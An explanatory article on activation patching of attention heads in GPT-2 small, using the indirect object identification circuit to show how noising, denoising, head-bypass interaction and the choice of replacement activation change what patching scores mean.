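# How much of an attention head's causal role activation patching can isolate

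## Attention heads, circuits and the patching experiment

Activation patching is an experimental technique for studying how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies an intermediate result into a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms a network learns in training. In language models, researchers often apply it to attention heads, small units that move information from one word of a text to another, and use the results to support claims such as "this head copies names". How well the results support such a claim depends on how the head is connected to the rest of the model.

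### What a head computes

GPT language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the evidence about patching heads comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads. The heads in a layer work in parallel and are followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that processes each token position separately.

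Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Later components read from that sum rather than directly from earlier components. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

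The standard description of a head comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Write x[i] for the residual stream vector at position i. Up to a fixed scaling factor, the head computes:

```
where to read:   A[i,j] = softmax over j ≤ i of ( W_Q x[i] · W_K x[j] )
what to collect: r[i]   = sum over j of A[i,j] W_V x[j]
what to write:   h[i]   = W_O r[i]
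```

The four W matrices are fixed after training. The first line compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each position up to and including it, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The second line uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from those positions. The third line maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream.

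The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes based on what it read. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. Two heads can attend to the same word, such as "Mary", with the same weight, but one can write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" while the other writes one that lowers it. GPT-2 small contains heads of both kinds. A patch that replaces the whole output h mixes the two jobs. If the output changes, the head may have read from a different place, or it may have read from the same place and found something different.

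An early head's output can also affect a later head. It can alter the later head's queries or keys, which changes which positions that head attends to, or its values, which changes what information it moves from them.

### Why one output can be replaced, and why effects do not add up

Program code usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a plain sum in which each head has its own term:

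```
stream after the heads = stream before + h1 + h2 + ... + h12
```

Activation patching relies on the fact that a head's output is one term in a sum. A researcher can replace that term with another vector without changing the outputs of the other eleven heads in the layer or the outputs of earlier layers.

The heads' direct contributions to a logit roughly add up, because the final vector is a sum and each logit is close to a linear function of it. A head's effects through later components don't add up in this way, because those components read the altered sum and respond to it non-linearly. The softmax in a later head and the activation function in an MLP are both non-linear. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector each time a component reads it, divides by the spread of the whole vector, so a large contribution from one head shrinks the contributions of all the others. Elhage and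 colleagues got their linear picture from toy models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs, holding attention patterns fixed and setting layer normalisation aside, and none of these simplifications applies to GPT-2 small.

Suppose a neuron in a later MLP outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and outputs zero otherwise. A head contributes 1 to the input and the rest of the model contributes another 1, so the input is 2 and the neuron outputs 1. Removing either contribution lowers the output to 0, so each has an effect of 1, even though the two together produced only 1. Nothing about the neuron determines how to split that 1 between them.

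*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point. Every head has a bypass, which consists of the residual stream carrying earlier information past it and the other heads in its layer writing to that stream in parallel. A patch changes the head's output but not the bypass, and later layers compute a non-linear function of the two combined. Part of the patch's effect therefore comes from their interaction and cannot be credited to either alone.

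### The patching experiment, step by step

A patching experiment starts from two prompts that differ in the property under study but otherwise match as closely as possible, including in the number of tokens, so that positions line up. For example, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt, "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", keeps the grammar but changes all the names. No name occurs twice, so nothing indicates which person receives the drink.

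1. Cache. Run the model on one of the prompts and store the output of the head of interest.
2. Replace. Start a run on the other prompt, and when the computation reaches that head, overwrite its output with the stored vector. This can be done at one token position or at all of them.
3. Rerun. Let the model compute everything after that point from the altered residual stream. Earlier layers and the other heads of the same layer keep their values; later heads and MLPs respond to the change.
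4. Score. Compare the output with that of the run without the patch.

A head's measured effect can differ greatly between the two directions of patching, noising and denoising, because the rest of the model is in a different state in each. In noising, the model runs on the clean prompt with the head's output replaced by its output from the corrupted prompt, and the noising effect is the resulting drop in the output measure. In denoising, the model runs on the corrupted prompt with the head's clean output inserted, and the denoising effect is the resulting gain.

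Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why patching from a second prompt is better than deleting the head. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" also has to detect that the text is English and that it states a location. Deleting a component disrupts everything it contributes to these tasks. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only what differs between the two landmarks, while a patch from an Italian version of the sentence would test for language instead.

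For the output measure, most studies of this kind use the logit difference: here, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It ignores components that raise both names equally, such as any that merely favour a name as the next word, and it registers small effects that leave the top answer unchanged. To make results comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the denoising effect by the full gap between the clean run and the corrupted run. Noising has a mirror image of the same formula. With LD for logit difference:

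```
denoising score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)
noising score   = (LD clean − LD patched)     / (LD clean − LD corrupted)
```

Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of 3.5 and the corrupted run gives 0.5 (the model may give "Mary" a slightly higher logit than "John" even when the prompt contains neither). The gap is 3.0. Inserting the head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from 0.5 to 0.8, so the denoising score is 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.1. Inserting the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.6, so the noising score is 0.9 / 3.0 = 0.3.

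A score of 0 means that the patch made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it had as much effect as changing the whole prompt. Most scores fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. If noising some other head raised the logit difference from 3.5 to 4.1, its score would be −0.2, which would mean that the head had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer on this prompt. A score of 0.3 can't safely be read as "30 per cent of the behaviour", because scores need not add up to 1; in the earlier neuron example, each of the two contributions would score 1.

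Researchers patch each head separately and average the results over many prompt pairs to map which heads matter for the task. Zhang and Nanda, for example, used 500 prompts to map the heads of GPT-2 small.

### The running example: indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the most closely studied case in this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common first names, places and objects, each one token long. Every prompt introduces two names and repeats one, and the model has to supply the other. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

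Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts by keeping the templates and inserting three unrelated random names. Activations from other IOI sentences would have been worse replacements, because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and a patch or an average taken from those sentences would preserve that information.

A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output what is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out something like it, in seven groups. They call this set of heads, with the connections between them, a circuit. Names for single heads follow a fixed pattern: L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9. Both counts start at zero, so L9H9 sits in the tenth layer, and GPT-2 small runs from L0H0 to L11H11. (Some papers write 9.9 for the same head.)

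| Group | Heads | Reads from | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | the token just before; here, from "went" back to the first "John" | information about "John", at the position of "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | from the second "John" to the first | where the first "John" stands |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | from the second "John" to "went" | also where the first "John" stands |
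| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | from the last token to the second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | from the last token to "Mary" | a vector that raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | from the last token to the names | a vector that lowers the logit of the name they attend to |
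| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | varies from head to head | varies; as a group they do more of the name movers' work once those are gone |

The heads in the table act roughly in order from top to bottom. Early heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the second clause) carry this information to the last token, where the model has to predict the next one. There it enters the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it. Elsewhere, induction heads continue repeated text by raising the probability of "B" after an "A" if "A B" appeared earlier. In this circuit, surprisingly, their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". It is not certain why the model has negative name movers, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they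 hedge the prediction, which limits the penalty in training when it is wrong.

These labels rest on several kinds of evidence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues first used path patching, a variant in which the replaced output reaches only chosen later parts of the model, to find the heads that act directly on the logits. They then measured how much these heads attended to the right name, and found an average attention weight of 0.59. To test copying without patching, they passed the residual stream vector of a name through each head's value and output matrices and read off the logits. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Other labels are looser. L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have diffuse attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their groups.

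Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and later work on patching relies heavily on it. It is still a hypothesis about one task in one small model, and the original tests of it show gaps. The circuit retained 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when the researchers replaced every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs. Knocking out all of them after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads do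 not do the task on their own.

### Where the method came from

Patching adapts causal mediation analysis, a method from causal inference for measuring how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In a patching experiment, the treatment is the change of prompt, the mediator is the head's output and the outcome is the logit difference. Vaidvanathan and colleagues trace the quantity that patching estimates to work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 2001. Vig and colleagues applied the analysis to language models in 2020, studying gender bias with pairs of sentences that differed in a single pronoun. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used the same operation, which they called interchange intervention, for a different purpose, testing whether an activation stands for a variable in a proposed algorithm. Meng and colleagues followed in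 2022 with causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors of the words that name the subject, restored clean activations piece by piece, and located factual recall mainly in MLPs in the middle layers. All these names are now used for the same basic operation, but Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some writers mean only the version with random noise and others mean denoising in general.

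### What "this head does X" can mean

These studies used the same procedure to investigate different things. The S-inhibition heads, for example, are usually described as steering the name movers away from the repeated name. That description combines claims about how large the heads' effect is, which path it takes and what information it carries.

A patching score indicates how much the output depends on a head, for the prompts and direction of patching used, but not the route by which the head affects the output. L8H6, for example, writes to the residual stream at the last token, and from there its output could affect the logits directly, through the queries of the name movers, or through the negative name movers. An ordinary patch measures the total effect through all of these routes.

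A patch from a prompt with three unrelated names cannot show which variable the head carries. A name mover could avoid "John" because it receives the name, or because it receives the position of the first "John" in the sentence. The patch removes both kinds of information together, so its score would look the same either way. Wang and colleagues used specially built prompts to separate them, patching all four S-inhibition heads at once. When the replacement carried the right position and a random name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it carried the right name and the wrong position, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John" on average. Position therefore matters more than the name, though both have an effect. This result applies to the four heads as a group and does not show what L8H6 carries by itself.

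## What the score from patching one head measures

A head can have a large noising effect and a denoising effect of zero, or the reverse. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to an interaction between the head and its bypass. In their measurements on GPT-2 small, this interaction is often larger than one of the two effects.

### Four runs of the model

Let h be the head's output on the clean prompt. Let r be its bypass on the same prompt, that is, the stream from the layer below plus the outputs of the other eleven heads. Let h' and r' be the same quantities on the corrupted prompt. The later layers receive the sum of a bypass term and a head term, and from that sum they compute the logit difference, Y. Two choices for each term give four runs:

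```
Y(r,  h )   clean run
Y(r,  h')   clean run with the head noised
Y(r', h )   corrupted run with the head denoised
Y(r', h')   corrupted run
```

A clean bypass does not mean that later heads keep their clean values, since they respond to the patch. The two patching effects and the interaction are differences between these runs:

```
noising effect   = Y(r,  h) − Y(r,  h')
denoising effect = Y(r', h) − Y(r', h')
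interaction      = noising effect − denoising effect
                 = Y(r, h) − Y(r, h') − Y(r', h) + Y(r', h')
```

It follows that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. This is plain arithmetic and holds for any model and any pair of prompts. The earlier worked example supplies numbers for all four runs:

| | Head clean | Head corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | 3.5 | 2.6 |
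| Bypass corrupted | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The noising effect is 0.9 (top row) and the denoising effect is 0.3 (bottom row). The interaction is the difference, 0.6, so two thirds of the noising effect depended on the bypass being clean.

The table also shows the effect of the bypass. With the head corrupted, changing the bypass from corrupted to clean raises the logit difference from 0.5 to 2.6, a gain of 2.1. With the head clean, the same change raises it from 0.8 to 3.5, a gain of 2.7. The two gains differ by 0.6, the same interaction as when the head is changed and the bypass is held fixed. The gap of 3.0 between the clean and corrupted runs is the sum of 0.3 from the head alone, 2.1 from the bypass alone and 0.6 that appears only when both are clean.

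Every head in a transformer has a bypass, so a researcher cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different head. Even in the first layer, the token embeddings bypass the heads and reach every later layer. In models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, such as the Pythia family, a head's bypass also includes the MLP in its own layer.

In causal inference, a "recanting witness" is a variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and by a route around it. When such a variable is present, ordinary experiments cannot isolate the effect along one of these routes. Every attention head has this problem because the vector it reads from the residual stream also continues past it.

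### The names of these quantities

Researchers who come to patching from causal mediation analysis use other names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. The latter is "pure" because the change of prompt reaches the output only through the head, while the bypass stays in its corrupted state. They take this usage from VanderWeele's *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (2013), which showed that what people often treat as an indirect effect splits into a pure part and an interactive part.

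Judea Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" differently, although patching studies usually cite him for the definition. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) holds the treatment at its reference value and gives the mediator the value it would have had under treatment. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term for the noising effect instead, and explain in a footnote that they depart from Pearl because noising is the more common practice. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using the terms "total" and "pure" natural indirect effect.

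Pearl also proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. For patching, the reverse change goes from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, and its indirect effect is the noising effect with the sign flipped. The full gap therefore equals the bypass effect measured with a corrupted head plus the noising effect (2.1 + 0.9 = 3.0 in the example). It also equals the bypass effect measured with a clean head plus the denoising effect (2.7 + 0.3 = 3.0). The first sum includes the interaction in the noising effect, and the second includes it in the bypass effect. In a linear model the interaction is zero, so both sums split the gap the same way.

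Some epidemiologists split the total into four parts instead of three. The extra part is a second interaction term that depends on a fixed reference value the analyst picks for the mediator. The formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* show that this term is zero when the reference is the value the mediator takes without treatment. In patching, that value is the head's corrupted output, so three parts are enough.

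Networks are easier to study than patients in one respect. Pearl notes that isolating a natural effect for each individual would require testing the same people with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. A researcher can run a network on both prompts and insert any activation into either run. All four values, one for each combination of prompt and head activation, are exact measurements for that pair of prompts. The remaining difficulty is interpreting them.

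### Three toy cases

Suppose the head's output and the bypass each equal 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the later layers combine them in one of three ways.

| Output | Clean run | Head noised | Head denoised | Corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head AND bypass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Head OR bypass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
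| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the AND case, the behaviour needs both inputs, as in the earlier neuron example. Corrupting the head destroys the behaviour, but restoring the head in a corrupted run has no effect because the other input is still missing. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit of this kind that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the head supplies "Nobel" but not "Peace", because the vector for "Peace" travels along the residual stream (the bypass) and not through the head.

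In the OR case, either input is enough. Noising the head has no effect because the clean bypass still produces the behaviour, whereas denoising the head restores the behaviour fully. A later component that saturates behaves this way, because a second input adds nothing once the first has pushed the component's output to its maximum. The average is the only one of the three cases in which noising and denoising agree and a score of 0.5 can safely be read as half of the behaviour.

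Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. A head in the AND case is necessary but not sufficient, and in the OR case the reverse is true. A researcher who has run only one test therefore cannot infer the result of the other.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the three cases into a procedure for finding circuits. They consider several components that feed into one receiving component and call the additive case an ADDER gate. They prove that noising finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but can miss inputs to OR gates, while denoising finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but can miss inputs to AND gates. After running both, they assign connections that appear only under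 noising to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising to OR gates, and those that appear under both to ADDER gates. In language models, they found that OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task needs.

The sorting requires a cut-off for how large an effect must be to count. Chen and colleagues point out that if the cut-offs for noising and denoising are not on the same scale, some additive connections end up in the AND or OR class. Real heads also rarely match a pure case. A head with a noising effect of 0.9 and a denoising effect of 0.3 is somewhere between AND and additive, and the interaction measures where it falls between them without assigning it to a class.

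### What makes the interaction large or small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the size of the interaction from the shape of Ψ, the function that the later layers compute. Ψ takes the residual stream just after the head has written to it and returns the logit difference. Let δ_head = h − h' be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_bypass = r − r' the change in the bypass. The four runs then correspond to the corners of a parallelogram. One corner is the corrupted stream, and the other three add δ_head, δ_bypass, or both to it.

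Picture Ψ as the height of a surface above this parallelogram. The denoising effect is the climb along δ_head starting from the corrupted corner. The noising effect is the climb along the opposite, parallel edge, where the bypass is already clean. If the surface is a flat sheet, tilted or not, the two climbs are equal. If it bends, the slope along δ_head changes as the bypass moves from corrupted to clean, and the climbs differ. Adding up that change in slope over the whole parallelogram gives the interaction exactly:

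```
interaction   = δ_headᵀ · H · δ_bypass
|interaction| ≤ |δ_head| · |δ_bypass| · (greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)
```

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram, and the bars around a vector mean its length. The result requires Ψ to be smooth. This holds for GPT-2 because the softmax, layer normalisation and the MLP activation function all have derivatives of every order.

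As a one-dimensional example of the formula, let Ψ(z) = z², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere, and let the corrupted stream be 0. Suppose the head moves the stream by 0.5 and the bypass by 2. Ψ is then 0 for the corrupted run, 0.25 with the head denoised, 4 with the head noised and 6.25 for the clean run. The noising effect is 2.25 and the denoising effect is 0.25. The interaction is the difference between them, 2, which equals the head's step times the bypass's step times the second derivative (0.5 × 2 × 2). Doubling the head's step to 1 doubles the interaction to 4.

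The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the head or the bypass unaffected. It is also zero, however far apart the prompts are, if Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) on the parallelogram, or is any other function in which the effects of the two steps add. The interaction can be zero even when none of these conditions holds, because positive and negative curvature can cancel.

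The formula multiplies the two changes, so making the prompts more similar shrinks the interaction faster than it shrinks the effects. If both changes shrink to a tenth of their size and the curvature stays about the same, the interaction shrinks to about a hundredth, while a head's effect shrinks only to about a tenth. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this to explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun in their sentences, found nearly equal effects in the two directions and assumed there was no interaction.

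In GPT-2 small, they also tested how the interaction depends on the distance between the replacement activation and the clean one. For six heads with different roles in the IOI circuit, they moved the replacement activation step by step from the head's clean value to its corrupted value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The interaction was negative for the name mover L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6.

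### How often the two scores disagree

People who use patching to select heads need to know whether noising and denoising rank the heads in the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored every head in both directions and computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
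| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped in the corrupted prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

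In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. In the subject-verb task, the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small differ only in the choice of corrupted prompt, which therefore accounts for the fall from 0.919 to 0.509.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues relate the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. That fits most of the table but not the greater-than task, where, in the version they describe, the corrupted prompt only replaces the last two digits of the first year with 01. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide. The formula depends on how far the activations move and how sharply Ψ bends between them, which a researcher can learn only by running the patches.

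A rank correlation also gives every head the same weight, including the many that hardly matter. In the IOI data for GPT-2 small, the 98 heads ranked 32 to 129 under denoising all have mean effects between +0.006 and −0.012, so their order is close to arbitrary. This probably lowers the correlation, but it does not fully explain the disagreement, because the heads with the largest effects also change rank. The top head under denoising is twelfth under noising, and the top head under noising is 133rd under denoising.

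The results are very different for models built from known programs. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit when they test methods for finding circuits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs of a public benchmark. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

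The Tracr compiler gives each variable of the program its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it uses. The head and its bypass can therefore interact only if a later operation combines the head's output with something else that changes with the prompt, for example by comparing two counts. As a result, a patching method can do well on compiled models without being tested on the difficulty that dominates the IOI results.

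### The pattern in the IOI circuit

The most detailed measurements cover the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched each head at all token positions, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair consisted of an IOI sentence and a version with three unrelated names. The values below are means in units of logit difference for 11 of the heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
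|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
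| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |

The name movers resemble the OR case. Inserting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest denoising effect of any head, but removing that output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.294. L9H6 has the second-largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, yet noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473. Judged by noising alone, L9H6 would rank among the three most harmful heads in the model, even though it copies the right name to the output. This is partly due to self-repair, in which heads in later layers change what they contribute when a name mover's output is missing.

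The duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads resemble the AND case. Eight of these nine heads have denoising effects within 0.02 of zero, and the ninth, L0H1, is at −0.142. Their noising effects range from 0.059 to 1.082 and are almost entirely interaction. Much of this is due to the corrupted prompts, which contain no repeated name, so these heads, whose job is to detect duplicates, have none to detect. The corrupted prompts also contain neither "Mary" nor "John". L5H5's clean output points to the position of the first "John", but in the corrupted run a different name is there, so steering the name movers away from that position can hardly make the model prefer "Mary" to "John". The pointer is useful only together with the names it refers to, which reach the name movers along the bypass.

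The S-inhibition heads, which pass this pointer to the last token, show a weaker version of the same pattern. Three of the four have small positive denoising effects, between 0.127 and 0.254. The fourth, L8H6, has the largest noising effect in the model and a denoising effect of about zero.

Denoising either negative name mover lowers the logit difference and noising it raises the difference, so both directions show that these heads work against the right answer. L10H7 has a positive interaction, which means it lowers the logit difference less in clean surroundings than in corrupted ones. The interaction for L11H10 is so small that either score is adequate.

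The backup name movers vary in their interactions. Five of the eight have a negative interaction, as the name movers do. L9H7 has a positive one, 0.181, and those of L11H9 and L11H2 are close to zero. Wang and colleagues had already described the group as mixed, with only four of the eight behaving much like name movers. Those four rank between 4 and 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising.

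Each direction of patching therefore hides a different part of the circuit. A list of the 26 heads with the highest noising effects includes all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads but leaves out L9H6. The corresponding list for denoising starts with the three name movers and includes only one of those nine, L5H5, at rank 19. A separate denoising experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small agrees about the top of that list. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports patches to each head at the last token only, in which L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 restored the most and L10H7 had a strong negative effect. (The paper calls L10H7 a backup head, but in the classification of Wang and colleagues it is a negative name mover.)

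Heads with nearly the same noising effect can have very different denoising effects. L10H0, a name mover, and L5H9, an induction head, rank next to each other by noising effect, at 0.378 and 0.380, but their denoising effects are 0.821 and 0.006. L10H0's effect is less than half as large in the clean run as in the corrupted run, while L5H9's effect appears almost only in the clean run.

These effects are averages, and they vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the mean. L5H5's mean of 0.020 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.016 over 1,000 pairs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26. Restoring L5H5 does change the output on many individual prompts, but not always in the same direction. "No effect without the clean bypass" is therefore true of L5H5 only on average over this set of prompts.

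### Whether the interaction belongs to the head

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the denoising effect is exactly what the head transmits while every route around it stays at its corrupted value. This gives some support to the view that the denoising effect is the head's true contribution and the interaction is contamination to remove. However, the denoising effect still depends on the corrupted values of those other routes, just as the noising effect depends on their clean values.

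In the IOI prompts with swapped names, both prompts are ordinary IOI sentences, one with the answer "Mary" and the other with the answer "John". Nothing in the model makes one of them the baseline. If a researcher exchanges the labels "clean" and "corrupted" and scores the model on the other name, every head's denoising and noising effects trade places. A quantity that changes with the labels is hard to defend as a property of the head alone. This argument is weaker for prompts with three unrelated names, because the missing repetition gives a reason to call one prompt the baseline. But for those prompts, removing the interaction removes nearly everything that the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads do, and with it the part of the circuit that detects which name occurs twice.

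The opposite policy assigns the head the whole noising effect, on the ground that a head's role is what the model would lose without it in normal operation. This suits L5H5, which supplies something that other heads use. It also matches common practice, since most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising. But because the interaction is symmetric, the head and the bypass would each get full credit for the same behaviour in the AND case. In the OR case both score 0, so neither would get any credit. On IOI, a researcher following this policy would describe L9H6 as harming the task that it helps to perform.

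Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend keeping the interaction and reporting it separately as a diagnostic. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that epidemiologists too often treat this quantity as a statistical nuisance when it can reflect a real process. In one example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer while the reflux continues but heals if it stops. This effect is an interaction because the damage matters only while its cause is present. High doses of radiation, however, permanently damage the gonads and can cause infertility long after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know which kind of effect a patient has because removing the cause helps only with the interaction.

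The comparison applies well to the induction heads, whose role is to provide information that is useful given something else, so subtracting the interaction would subtract their role. Measuring the interaction takes little compute. The unpatched clean and corrupted runs can be reused for all heads, so each head needs two patched runs per pair of prompts instead of one. When the interaction is near zero, as for L11H10, noising and denoising agree, and a single score is a fair summary for those prompts. When it is large, the score describes the head together with its surroundings.

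The interaction is a much less dependable guide to what a head does. The induction heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions, although their jobs have little in common, and telling them apart requires the sign of the denoising effect. Wang and colleagues had also already established the groups in the IOI circuit by removing heads in many combinations. The measurements show that interactions agree with this existing classification, but nobody has yet shown that they could have produced it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept this limit and warn that in a model whose functions are spread over many components, each interaction would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. A single head's interaction also measures its dependence on the rest of the model as a whole, so finding out which other heads are involved requires patching heads together.

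A researcher can still make definite claims if each one rests on the right measurement. Noising tests whether the model needs L5H5 to prefer the right name on these prompts, and the effect of 1.082 supports that claim. Denoising tests whether L5H5 can produce the preference in a run without the original names, and the effect of 0.020 counts against it. Both results apply only to the chosen pair of prompts. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead of bringing in three new ones, the interaction almost vanishes, noising and denoising rank the heads in nearly the same order, and L5H5 drops from second place to below the top 26.

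## How the replacement activation changes the result

A head's patching score depends on how its own output differs from the vector the researcher replaces it with. Two researchers can patch the same head on the same clean prompt and get different scores if they choose different replacements, as the two results for L5H5 show. The replacement doesn't have to come from a prompt, and researchers have also used zeros, averages and fitted constants.

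### Kinds of replacement

Ablation means overwriting a component's output in order to remove what it contributes. Noising is ablation with a value from another prompt. The main options for a head are these:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps | Does a real input produce this value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | everything the head writes | nothing | almost never, because a head always writes a weighted average of what it reads |
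| Mean over a dataset | whatever varies across the dataset | whatever all its prompts have in common | usually not, though it is an average of real outputs |
| Value from another prompt | whatever differs between the two prompts | whatever the two prompts share | yes, but for the other prompt |
| Fitted constant | all information about the individual prompt | whatever constant content best preserves the model's predictions | usually not, because an optimiser finds it |

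Suppose a head's output is a single number, which is 6 on prompts where the right name comes first and 4 where it comes second, so the mean is 5. On a clean prompt with the value 6, zero ablation changes the output by 6 and mean ablation changes it by 1. Patching in the value from another prompt changes it by 2 if the right name comes second there, and by 0 if it comes first. Most of the change under zero ablation comes from removing the part of the output that is the same on every prompt. Later layers may depend on that part, for example to predict that a name comes next, but it does not indicate which name is right.

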